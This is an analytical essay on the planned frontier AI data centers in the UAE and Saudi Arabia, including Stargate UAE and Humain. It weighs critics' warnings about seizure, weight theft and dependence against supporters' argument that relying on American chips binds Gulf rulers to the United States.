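# Frontier-scale AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and the long-run balance of AI power

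## The planned campuses and the rulers behind them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two oil-exporting monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, plan to build AI data centers on a scale that is rare outside the United States. In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to the region, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Earlier that week, Saudi Arabia had launched a state AI company, Humain, which now aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030. American firms, above all the chip designer Nvidia, will supply most of the hardware. Voters cannot remove the hereditary rulers of either country, so the plans raise the question of who will control advanced AI some decades from now and to whom they will answer.

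### Compute, and why gigawatts measure it

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process huge quantities of text, images and practice problems, and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help, so companies guard the weights of their best models.

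Compute is the computing power that both jobs consume. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, likens it to oil because it is an input to almost everything else and gives leverage to the states that control it. He adds that compute is scarce and comes in grades. Training a state-of-the-art model takes the most advanced chips, in tightly connected clusters with a large and steady supply of electricity, and only a handful of firms and countries can combine these. The need for cheap electricity is one of the main constraints on where data centers go. The Gulf states have energy, capital and a location between Europe, Asia and Africa, and they want an income that outlasts oil.

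Developers state the size of a data center by the electrical power it can draw, because the chips change every few years while the grid connection, generators and cooling plant stay. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A current top-end Nvidia chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so a gigawatt can power several hundred thousand of them. Power is only a rough measure of compute. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a gigawatt in 2030 will provide a good deal more compute than a gigawatt today. Nor does a site's power capacity show what its chips are for, since the same hardware can usually train models or run them, although large-scale training needs much faster links between the chips.

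### The Abu Dhabi campus

Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, attended the unveiling of the campus on May 15, 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes plans for a 10-square-mile site powered by nuclear, solar and gas, which would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. Nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for fast service. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group founded in 2018, builds the campus and operates it with several American companies. The compute is for American hyperscalers (firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run cloud services worldwide) and other approved cloud providers. Both governments promised to tighten the checks on who rents it.

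A week later the companies gave details of the first part, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. According to their joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, operates it with the cloud company Oracle, so these two decide from day to day what the chips do. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, Cisco provides network security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The companies expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. They did not name an owner for the chips or the buildings. This matters because a data center's builder, owner and operator can be three separate parties with different rights.

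OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the agreement as two investments, the cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati funding for Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI also called it the first partnership in a program to help governments build "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with the US government.

That phrase is slightly at odds with the Commerce Department's account, in which the campus is a regional base for American cloud companies. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, went further than OpenAI and said in the joint release that the platform would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the world's most advanced models. The two accounts are compatible, because a ministry in Abu Dhabi can be a customer of an American cloud service hosted nearby. Still, they lead to different expectations about whether the campus is an American outpost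 or the future core infrastructure of the Emirati state.

The first gigawatt, at a cost of $30 billion, has been under construction since 2025. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the rest will probably go to a network of sites across the country instead of the single campus originally planned. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

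### Humain and the Saudi plan

Saudi Arabia has put its effort into one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched on May 12, 2025, and chairs. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owned Humain at the launch. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), the company's remit includes data centers, cloud services and its own AI models, among them a large language model for Arabic.

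PIF now owns 51% of Humain, and Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, owns 49%. They announced the closing of the deal on November 1, 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets, according to the companies' statement in Abdel Azim (2026), *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The deal brought Humain new money but not an owner independent of the state, because the Saudi government holds the great majority of Aramco's shares.

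Most of the 3 GW targeted for 2030 is still unbuilt. Humain's best-known project is a campus in Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea. The campus is planned to reach 360 MW, about an eighth of the target, and will open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Its first customer is Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, which signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to take up to 50 MW, as Arab News reported in *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The same day, The National reported a further 84 MW of Nvidia-based capacity, 50 MW of it for an American customer that Humain did not name (*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

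At Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company is the builder and two American companies operate the chips. In Saudi Arabia, a state company plans to build the data centers, lease space to foreign firms, and develop its own AI. How much control each tenant has over its own machines will depend on its lease, but the argument that American operators provide a safeguard fits Stargate UAE better than the Saudi plan.

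### How the two states are ruled

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. Under the 1971 constitution, the seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority, and choose a president from among themselves. Important decisions need five of the seven votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Abu Dhabi, which has most of the land and oil, leads in practice, and its ruler has held the presidency since the federation began. The 40-member Federal National Council advises but cannot block a law, and half its members are chosen in limited elections. Political parties are illegal. Freedom House, in *United Arab Emirates* (2026), concludes that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven rulers.

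Saudi Arabia has a single monarch, King Salman, who has reigned since 2015. His son Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince since 2017 and prime minister since 2022, holds day-to-day power, according to State Media Monitor's *Saudi Arabia*. The kingdom has no elected national legislature, and the king appoints the members of the advisory Shura Council. The nearest thing to a constitution is the Basic Law of Governance, which King Fahd issued by royal decree in 1992. It restricts the throne to descendants of the kingdom's founder and makes the king the final arbiter for the judicial, executive and regulatory authorities. The king can also change the Basic Law by decree. It reserved the office of prime minister for the king, so King Salman ordered an exception when he appointed Mohammed bin Salman.

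Outside ratings of the two systems agree closely. Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties, classes both as "Not Free":

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Total (of 100) | 18 | 9 |
| Political rights (of 40) | 5 | 1 |
| Civil liberties (of 60) | 13 | 8 |
| Independent judiciary (of 4) | 0 | 1 |

Neither total changed from the year before. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* says that the kingdom elects no officials at the national level and that the government relies on surveillance, the criminalization of dissent and oil-funded public spending to stay in power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts the Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic countries in the world. It puts Saudi Arabia in the bottom group on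 its liberal democracy index, alongside China, North Korea and Eritrea, and classifies the kingdom as a "closed autocracy", the lowest category.

These are expert judgments about rights and institutions. They are not forecasts of what a particular ruler would do with a data center, and they may miss informal restraints, such as the opinion of senior relatives or, in the UAE, of the other six rulers. The United States is the natural comparison, and its score on the same V-Dem index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, but they find that the electoral side of American democracy has so far held steady. The difference that matters here is that an American president who loses an election has to leave office, while in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh no domestic institution can remove, overrule or punish the ruler by a regular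 procedure. In what follows, "unaccountable ruler" means only this, and describes the office rather than the character of the person who holds it.

### Where the company ends and the state begins

In both countries, the people who run the AI companies also run the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, according to Reuters. If the security services made a request of G42, he would be the most senior person on both sides. The joint release on Stargate UAE also lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, the emirate's body for AI policy. The council's vice-chairman is the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and another member heads the state investment company Mubadala. Mubadala and G42 launched MGX, a $100 billion fund for AI infrastructure,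 in 2024, according to Soliman.

The Saudi chain is even shorter. Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister, chairman of PIF and chairman of Humain. If a minister asked Humain for something its managers thought improper, they could appeal to Humain's chairman or to the chairman of PIF, its majority shareholder, but both appeals would go to Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the minister's superior.

State ownership is common in democracies too. Norway's government owns most of its national oil company, and many democracies run power stations and railways. In the Gulf cases, however, no third party, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, can tell the state to leave the company alone or force either of them to explain an order. Foreign partners can supply some of that resistance, since OpenAI and Oracle have headquarters, shareholders and legal duties in the United States, and Washington can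 withhold chips. But the host state, meaning the state in whose territory a data center stands, controls the police, the power supply and the courts. How much control that gives it over a modern data center is partly a technical question, and experts disagree about the answer.

The dispute over the campuses involves two questions, and someone could worry about one but not the other. The first is whether the campuses create a new center of AI-enabled power at all. They might not if the Gulf ends up with a small share of the world's compute, or if hosting chips for American tenants gives a ruler little more than rent. The second is whether contracts, export conditions or treaties that governments and companies agree to today could still bind the rulers later, when the technology and perhaps the alliances are quite different. Mohammed bin Salman is 41 and could be on the throne in 2070, while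 the chips going into the first buildings will be obsolete within a decade.

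## The argument that the campuses give lasting AI power to unaccountable rulers

Critics of the Gulf campuses write from different angles, and few of them lay out every step of their reasoning. Put together from their work, and as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Compute is becoming one of the main sources of state power, as oil and steel did in earlier periods.
2. The host state has final physical control of a data center on its territory, whatever the lease or the operating contract says.
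3. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, no domestic institution can stop the ruler from using that control.
4. A ruler's promise to leave the machines alone lasts only while it suits him, and it does not bind his successor.
5. So a decision to build there may be impossible to undo once the sites are running and others depend on them.

The argument applies even if the present rulers are trustworthy. Mohammed bin Salman may mean to honor every contract that Humain signs, but he cannot guarantee that his successors will. A ruler can also influence an operator without sending in soldiers, because an operator who knows he could send them will hesitate to refuse him a favor. Still, the argument fails if one of its early steps fails. For example, if a seized data center is useless without its American operator, the lack of an independent court in Riyadh matters much less.

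### The warning of physical seizure

The best-known and most alarmed version of this argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), published eleven months before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi. Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on how to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive around 2027. He projected that the largest training cluster would need 10 GW by about 2028 and 100 GW by about 2030, the last figure being more than a fifth of American electricity production. Companies could not easily find that much power at home. He wrote that Middle Eastern governments were offering it to get their rulers "a seat at the AGI-table".

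In a short passage headed "The Clusters of Democracy", Aschenbrenner asks whether anyone wants a "capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control the infrastructure for a new Manhattan Project. He argues that the host could steal the weights of the most advanced models and perhaps pass them to China, since physical access makes it easier to extract secrets from the electrical and other signals a machine gives off. It could also seize the data centers when the race to AGI heats up, then build and run AGI itself. Even the implicit threat of doing so would give the ruler leverage over the technology. He calls this an "irreversible security risk" and wants the clusters in America or in close democratic allies.

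He objects so strongly because he sees a parallel with nuclear weapons. He thinks making chips abroad is like having uranium deposits abroad, while putting the data center abroad is like building and storing the bombs there. He also denies that the United States needs Gulf energy. He estimates that about 1,200 new gas wells in the Appalachian shale could fuel a 100 GW cluster, and that the 40 rigs then working in the area could drill them in under a year. Turbines would be harder to get, but he blames permitting rules and climate commitments for most of the difficulty.

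Aschenbrenner argues at length that compute will bring power, and he treats the host's physical control as obvious. The passage describes the rulers with little more than adjectives. He uses the word "irreversible" because he expects a short race in which a lead of a few months could decide who dominates militarily, so nobody could undo a seizure at the wrong moment. Someone who expects slower and more even progress has less reason to use the word.

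Aschenbrenner hoped democracies would join forces before it came to that. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blogger's scorecard of the essay's predictions, describes the plan as three rings. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the core members of NATO would develop AGI together, under a pact like the 1943 Quebec Agreement on nuclear cooperation. Non-aligned states would get a share of the benefits, in an arrangement modeled on Atoms for Peace, the American civilian nuclear aid program. Export controls and deterrence would hold back authoritarian rivals.

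By May 2026 no such bloc of democracies existed, and Washington had loosened its export controls. In November 2025 it authorized 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and Humain. Dubach concludes that the middle ring did form, but through commercial sales. He calls this verdict provisional because some of the essay's deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade. He also finds that its forecasts about computing and energy have been much more accurate than those about politics. The failed forecast does not refute the warning, because a seizure would be just as harmful without the coalition, and there would be fewer allied sites to fall back on.

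### Compute as a source of state power

In *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make a calmer case that hosting matters. They argue that countries can tax the data centers on their soil, decide who has access to them and regulate what they do. Governments can influence compute more than anything else AI needs, because a country can acquire it faster than it can train researchers, and because it is physical, so officials can find and inspect it.

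Hosting data centers gives a government advantages that buying AI services from abroad does not. A host can require cloud companies to take local partners, keep data in the country and pass on know-how. A company that has spent billions on a site has less bargaining power than one that serves the same customers from another continent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a state that trains and runs its defense models at home need not fear that a foreign provider will cut it off in a crisis. If automation moves income from wages to company profits, the states where those companies operate will also still have something to tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit percentage of world supply could give its host leverage, if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline.

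They do not claim that hosting amounts to ownership. The host does not automatically control the models on the chips, and a model that runs locally falls behind without its developer's updates. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that compute has no single point of capture because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers together. That makes an old-style embargo harder to mount. But the paper also warns that a country could divert chips meant for civilian use to a military program or use them to tighten authoritarian control.

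Together, the two think tanks support a moderate version of the claim. Hosting the data centers gives a government leverage over companies and customers, and perhaps use of the machines in an emergency, but not the kind of control over AI that a large oil producer has over its own wells.

### Rulers whom nobody can overrule

Any host state can send police into a data center. If Finland's government did so without good cause, it would have to answer to its courts, its parliament and, at the next election, its voters. The rulers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would not face those checks.

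Two of the three Carnegie authors, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), had made this argument a year earlier in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a *Foreign Policy* essay. They wrote it a week before the Abu Dhabi unveiling, when the Trump administration was considering sales of hundreds of thousands or even millions of advanced chips. They warned that unlimited exports would leave the century's most important technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes" whose interests are far from America's. They did not think any amount of American technology or investment would make the two states fully trustworthy. Because the essay and the 2026 paper share these authors, they are closer to one source than to two independent ones.

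The later paper also raises concerns about accidents. Secrecy, targets set from above and reluctance to report bad news helped cause the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the same habits to make AI more dangerous when authoritarian governments develop it. This concern applies more to Humain's own models than to a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle operate.

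In *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (2025), Dima Toukan, a researcher on governance and development in the Arab world, finds that Gulf governments' rules for AI are mostly national strategies and ethical guidelines that aren't binding. The Emirati and Saudi strategies acknowledge social and ethical concerns but give more weight to the economy. Because governments lead most of the region's AI development, she thinks they may neglect safeguards or adopt them only for show. She also expects little outside pressure, because the American deals come only with commercial-grade security safeguards.

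Toukan also notes that after the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, these states used their oil money to prop up other Arab governments and back counterrevolutionary forces across the region. If AI gives the Gulf rulers new power, that power may also affect people outside their borders.

The argument's least supported claim is that a ruler's promise will not last. Aschenbrenner assumes this when he uses the word "capricious", as do Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy when they write of "whims". The reasoning behind such words is that a promise no court can enforce holds only while the ruler finds it useful. But a ruler can find a promise useful for a very long time, especially if he needs next year's chips from the people he made it to. The two states' record with foreign investors would be better evidence than a general view of monarchs.

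### How the head of Anthropic ranks the risk

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, gives the possibility of seizure a place in a longer list. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He asks his readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Whoever commands such a workforce could use it for surveillance, propaganda, autonomous weapons and strategy. He then names the actors who worry him, "in order of severity":

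1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries with large data centers
4. AI companies, including his own

Amodei writes that non-democratic host countries "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. His entry on these countries names neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia, though both fit the description. He considers this danger smaller than the one from China and fundamentally different, because most of these countries have no company that produces frontier models. They could use a seized data center to run frontier AI on a large scale, but not to advance it. He adds that most of them are less repressive than China. He concludes that it is "a risk to keep in mind".

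In a footnote to the passage, Amodei grants that there are arguments for large data centers in countries with other forms of government, particularly if companies from democracies control them, because the extra capacity could help democracies compete with China. He sees little risk unless the sites are very large, but on balance he advises caution about placing very large ones where institutional safeguards and the rule of law are less well established.

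Amodei ranks democracies above hosts like the Gulf states as a risk for AI misuse because democracies have the strongest AI. Democracies have laws to keep the army and intelligence services from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those laws. Some of these safeguards, he writes, are already eroding in some democracies. He still supports arming democracies with AI, within limits. On his account, moving a data center from Abu Dhabi to Texas would reduce the risk of misuse by a Gulf government but leave some risk of misuse by a democratic one.

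Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ most on what a ruler could do after seizing a campus. Aschenbrenner imagines him building AGI, while Amodei imagines him running the models already there. The chips would often allow both, so whether he could build AGI depends on whether the country also has the researchers and methods. In 2026 that favors Amodei's view. But his ranking describes present abilities, and a country without a frontier developer now may have one in twenty years. Humain already has the task of building its own models.

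Amodei gives no figure for "very large". Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a 100 MW site large but no longer big enough for frontier training. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is ten times that size, so the planned campuses very likely meet his threshold. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter, since his company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, an operator of Stargate UAE.

### What would make the decision hard to undo

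Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that operators replace their equipment every three to six years. A host that lost access to new chips would therefore soon have outdated hardware, whereas an oil field keeps its value for decades. If the decision to build in the Gulf is irreversible, it must be because of something that lasts longer than the hardware.

Aschenbrenner treats lasting power as the outcome of the AI race. Amodei describes a similar mechanism, in which each generation of AI helps design the next and the leader may pull ahead permanently. This helps whoever leads in developing AI, and Amodei himself says that the non-democratic countries hosting data centers do not. The mechanism therefore gives more reason to worry about China or the United States than about the host countries.

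Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worry that the United States could come to depend on the Gulf for AI. Their essay opens with Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, an example of a government giving up something valuable before it knows what it has. Alaska has since earned more than $180 billion from oil. They also argue that dependence might grow without anyone choosing it. Once one AI developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals feel they must do the same, and the industry gradually moves abroad. The result could resemble America's reliance on Middle Eastern oil, which the country spent half a century trying to end.

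Dependence on the campuses is the most convincing route to a lasting problem, because it requires neither a sudden breakthrough nor an Emirati frontier model. But the comparison with oil also suggests a limit. Oil can be extracted only where it is found, while a company can build a data center wherever it can get power and a permit, and even the dependence on oil eventually eased. It would be fairer to call dependence on the campuses slow and expensive to reverse than irreversible.

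The effects could also last if AI helps the rulers themselves stay in power, a possibility that Amodei, Toukan and the Carnegie paper all raise. If they are right, one unaccountable ruler would be followed by another.

### The proposal for a democratic coalition

Critics of the Gulf sites have to say where else the data centers should go. *The Compute Coalition* proposes a loose network of democracies, without a formal organization or agreement on every question of AI policy. The network is meant to keep the "center of gravity" of AI in the democratic world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead in the buildout, but do not ask for it to go faster overall.

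Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate and wind, and Australia sun. Japan and the Netherlands would contribute advanced chipmaking equipment, and Norway its sovereign wealth fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Member governments would speed up approval of one another's investments, work together on critical minerals and AI safety research, and agree on how companies report incidents. The boldest suggestion is to give members better access to American chips. The Biden administration tried something similar with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, but the Carnegie paper favors a version negotiated with allies.

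Each member would also have to build faster at home, because speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks in the paper's cost model. The UAE ranks first among the ten countries compared, so companies left to themselves have good reasons to go to Abu Dhabi.

A subsection headed "What About the Gulf?" discusses the region as an alternative, in a milder tone than the 2025 essay. It recommends that the United States work with the Gulf states but not rely on them too much, and cites their close ties to the Chinese government, their wish to use AI for surveillance and social control, and the danger of war. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon cloud data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Gulf sites are also too far from Asia and Oceania to give customers there fast service, and they cannot satisfy laws that require data to stay in another country. The Gulf countries also generate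 much less electricity than the United States, with a combined total of just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023 against about 4,300.

The objections about missiles, distance and a small grid would also apply to a democracy in the same place. The doubt about capacity weakens the larger worry about lasting power, because rulers who cannot build at scale will not hold much of the world's compute.

The division between coalition members and outsiders is also blurred. France is planning a data center venture of more than $30 billion with the UAE, backed by the Emirati fund MGX. India's power plants help put the coalition well ahead of China in electricity, but Toukan cites both India and the United States as examples of democratic decline. The Trump administration has its own coalition project, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first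 step but suspect that it may focus mainly on the Gulf for data centers.

### Leaks to China, and surveillance today

This worry is often raised together with two others. The more common of the two is that chips or American secrets will reach China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* observed in September 2025 that many policy discussions of the deals centered on security risks, such as chips being diverted to China or accessed remotely from there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give reasons to take this seriously. China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two countries' air forces have exercised together in Xinjiang. When G42 cut its ties with the Chinese company Huawei in 2023, Beijing did not protest, which they find suspicious. Saudi Arabia sells more oil to China than to any other country.

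A complete break between the Gulf states and Beijing would end the worry about China, but it would not weaken the argument about unaccountable rulers. It might even give those rulers more AI power, because Washington would feel safer sending more chips.

The other worry is that these governments already spy on residents and on critics abroad. Toukan points to their record of surveillance and transnational repression (the pursuit of opponents in other countries), and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say that both states have spied on American citizens. The governments built this record before the gigawatt campuses existed, and canceling the campuses would not erase it. A reforming king could stop the spying and still leave his heir with a great deal of compute and no one to answer to. The record is useful evidence of how rulers behave without checks, but it concerns present conduct rather than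 the balance of power over decades.

### How serious the critics think it is

Aschenbrenner would allow no such clusters in the Gulf, while the others would allow some. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy outlined a deal under which American companies could build some data centers with partners such as G42, but would keep their largest and most sophisticated operations out of the region. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, pass their own export control laws, and let American companies and officials check how the technology is used.

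Amodei asks for caution about very large sites. Toukan is even more tentative and does not oppose the data centers. She thinks AI could strengthen either the autocratic or the democratic tendencies in the region, depending partly on the rules, and that it is too early to judge the Gulf's approach. She recommends looking more closely at whether the rules should be binding.

Apart from Aschenbrenner, these writers mostly disagree about quantities, which they leave vague. "Over-rely" could mean a tenth of America's compute or a third. The 2025 proposal is the most specific, but it does not settle whether 5 GW in the UAE is too much. That would depend largely on what OpenAI and the other tenants run there, and on whether they keep their biggest training runs in places like Texas.

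## The argument that building in the Gulf ties its rulers to the United States

Supporters of the campuses usually agree with critics that compute brings power, but conclude that American companies should therefore take part in the projects. They argue that a ruler who gets his chips, cloud software and security rules from the United States has to stay on good terms with Washington to keep his machines up to date, while a ruler whom Washington had turned away would have no such reason. If they are right, dependence on American supply could restrain these rulers, which no domestic institution does.

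Most of the people who make this case have some stake in it. The Trump administration negotiated the deals, and OpenAI is an operator of Stargate UAE. Among the analysts, Pablo Chavez used to lead public policy at Google Cloud. Mohammed Soliman works for an advisory firm, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, funded his two papers. These interests don't make their argument wrong, and Chavez criticizes some of the deals as strongly as the deals' opponents do.

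### The American government's reasons

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the official case in a statement at the Abu Dhabi unveiling in May 2025. As The National (2025) reported, he promised that American companies would operate the data centers and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region". He also said the agreement had strong guarantees against the diversion of American technology. These assurances cover who runs the data centers and where the technology might leak, but they don't limit what an Emirati ministry may do with the compute it rents.

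The administration also wanted Emirati money. As Fast Company Middle East described the White House's terms, the UAE will invest in American data centers at least as large as the ones it builds at home and bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States.

These terms fit a wider policy of spreading American technology. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, compares the global role the administration hopes American AI will play to that of the dollar. The comparison is useful because foreign banks that use dollars for convenience also expose themselves to American sanctions. Washington went further in July 2026 and moved the UAE into a more favorable category for export controls.

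### How OpenAI reconciles the project with "democratic AI"

Two weeks before the companies announced Stargate UAE, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build on what it calls democratic AI. The UAE, a federation of monarchies, became the program's first partner. OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, and gave three examples: people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

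The most direct defense of building in the Gulf comes from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who argued that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. He called this a bet that "engagement is better than containment", according to WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, and granted that such bets have sometimes failed. He did not explain how renting out compute would loosen a monarchy's hold on power. Freedom House's scores for the UAE had not changed a year later, although a year is too short to judge such a bet.

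OpenAI's other answer is that its rules apply everywhere. Its policy on adapting ChatGPT to different countries states that the company's "red-line principles" on safety and human rights cover every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. The Emirati market will test this. In February 2026, OpenAI was in talks with G42 about a special version of ChatGPT for the UAE, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI makes such versions by training a finished model further, which can teach it a local dialect or make it comply with local restrictions. Semafor also noted that users in countries with strict censorship may turn to open models that they can run themselves. If OpenAI refused a government something, the government could do the same, since the red lines apply only to OpenAI's models and other chips in the country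 can run other models.

OpenAI has also written principles for national security partnerships, which cover police, military and intelligence customers. It rules out mass domestic surveillance and says that "regimes unaccountable to their populations" should not decide how governments use AI. But it concedes that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For them, strategic alignment with the United States may count but should not be decisive. OpenAI will also consider democratic governance, individual rights and meaningful oversight, and it may suspend or end a partnership. The UAE would do badly on all three tests, which leaves strategic alignment as the main argument for working with its security services. The principles do not cover a data center lease or a health ministry's chatbot.

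OpenAI's security policy for foreign sites is more reassuring to critics than its talk of democracy. One of the policy's three principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI must approve anyone who gets access to its models, and it reviews each new model before deployment because some may be too risky for some locations. If OpenAI follows this policy, Abu Dhabi will have a great deal of compute but will still need an American company's permission to run that company's best models.

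### How the dependence would work

Supporters argue that the need for chips ties the Gulf states to the United States. The Gulf states do not make advanced AI chips, and for very large sites they have had to buy from American designers. The chips need American software, and most of the big cloud systems that rent them out are also American. Because the hardware ages quickly, a ruler who wants to stay near the frontier has to buy more every few years. In his 2026 primer, Soliman calls this relationship "compute-for-alignment", to distinguish it from the older bargain in which Washington protected oil producers. The Gulf states commit themselves to American standards and equipment, and each new data center makes switching more expensive.

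In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Chavez (2025) argues that the United States can build its preferences into the infrastructure through security standards, audit requirements and software that controls who can use which chips. He calls this "programmable soft power". These controls operate continuously, whereas diplomats can only object after something has gone wrong.

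G42 offers partial evidence for this argument, because it gave up valuable Chinese ties to get advanced American chips. In 2023, the White House objected to the company's Chinese connections, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the UAE could not work with both sides. G42 then removed Huawei equipment and reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms.

However, *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a Google-supported study for the Atlantic Council, reports that G42's China fund went to Lunate, a separate company with the same chairman. Other large Emirati companies still work with both Chinese and American partners. The pressure changed what G42 owned, but it did not end the wider Emirati policy of balancing between the two powers. Because the pressure concerned China, an issue on which Washington was ready to insist, the episode is weak evidence about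 whether Washington would use the same pressure to stop an abuse against people in the UAE.

Another part of the argument is that the Gulf could help relieve shortages in the United States. Soliman cites a December 2024 estimate that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity, and the share could reach 12% by 2028. Companies that cannot get a grid connection in Virginia could put some of their machines in Abu Dhabi, while Gulf funds help pay for power plants and data centers in America. The UAE Embassy's *President Trump and President HH Mohammed Bin Zayed AI Campus* (2025) describes AI and technology as driving a planned $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

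Soliman admits that as long as factories can make only so many chips, each one that goes to the Gulf may be one fewer for Europe or another ally. He proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expand, possibly by building a factory in the Gulf. That might ease the shortage, but a factory in the Gulf would also give the rulers there some of the chipmaking capacity whose absence is supposed to keep them dependent.

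Supporters also consider what would happen if Washington refused. Some critics would put the largest sites in allied democracies instead. Soliman replies that America's old alliances would survive if some data centers went elsewhere, but that a refusal might end its influence in the Gulf. The rulers would still have their money and energy, and they would look for other partners. American companies would have no staff on the sites and no contracts to enforce, and they would know less about what happened there. But the rulers would probably also have much less compute, so a refusal would make them weaker as well as more independent. Which effect matters more depends on how long that weakness would last.

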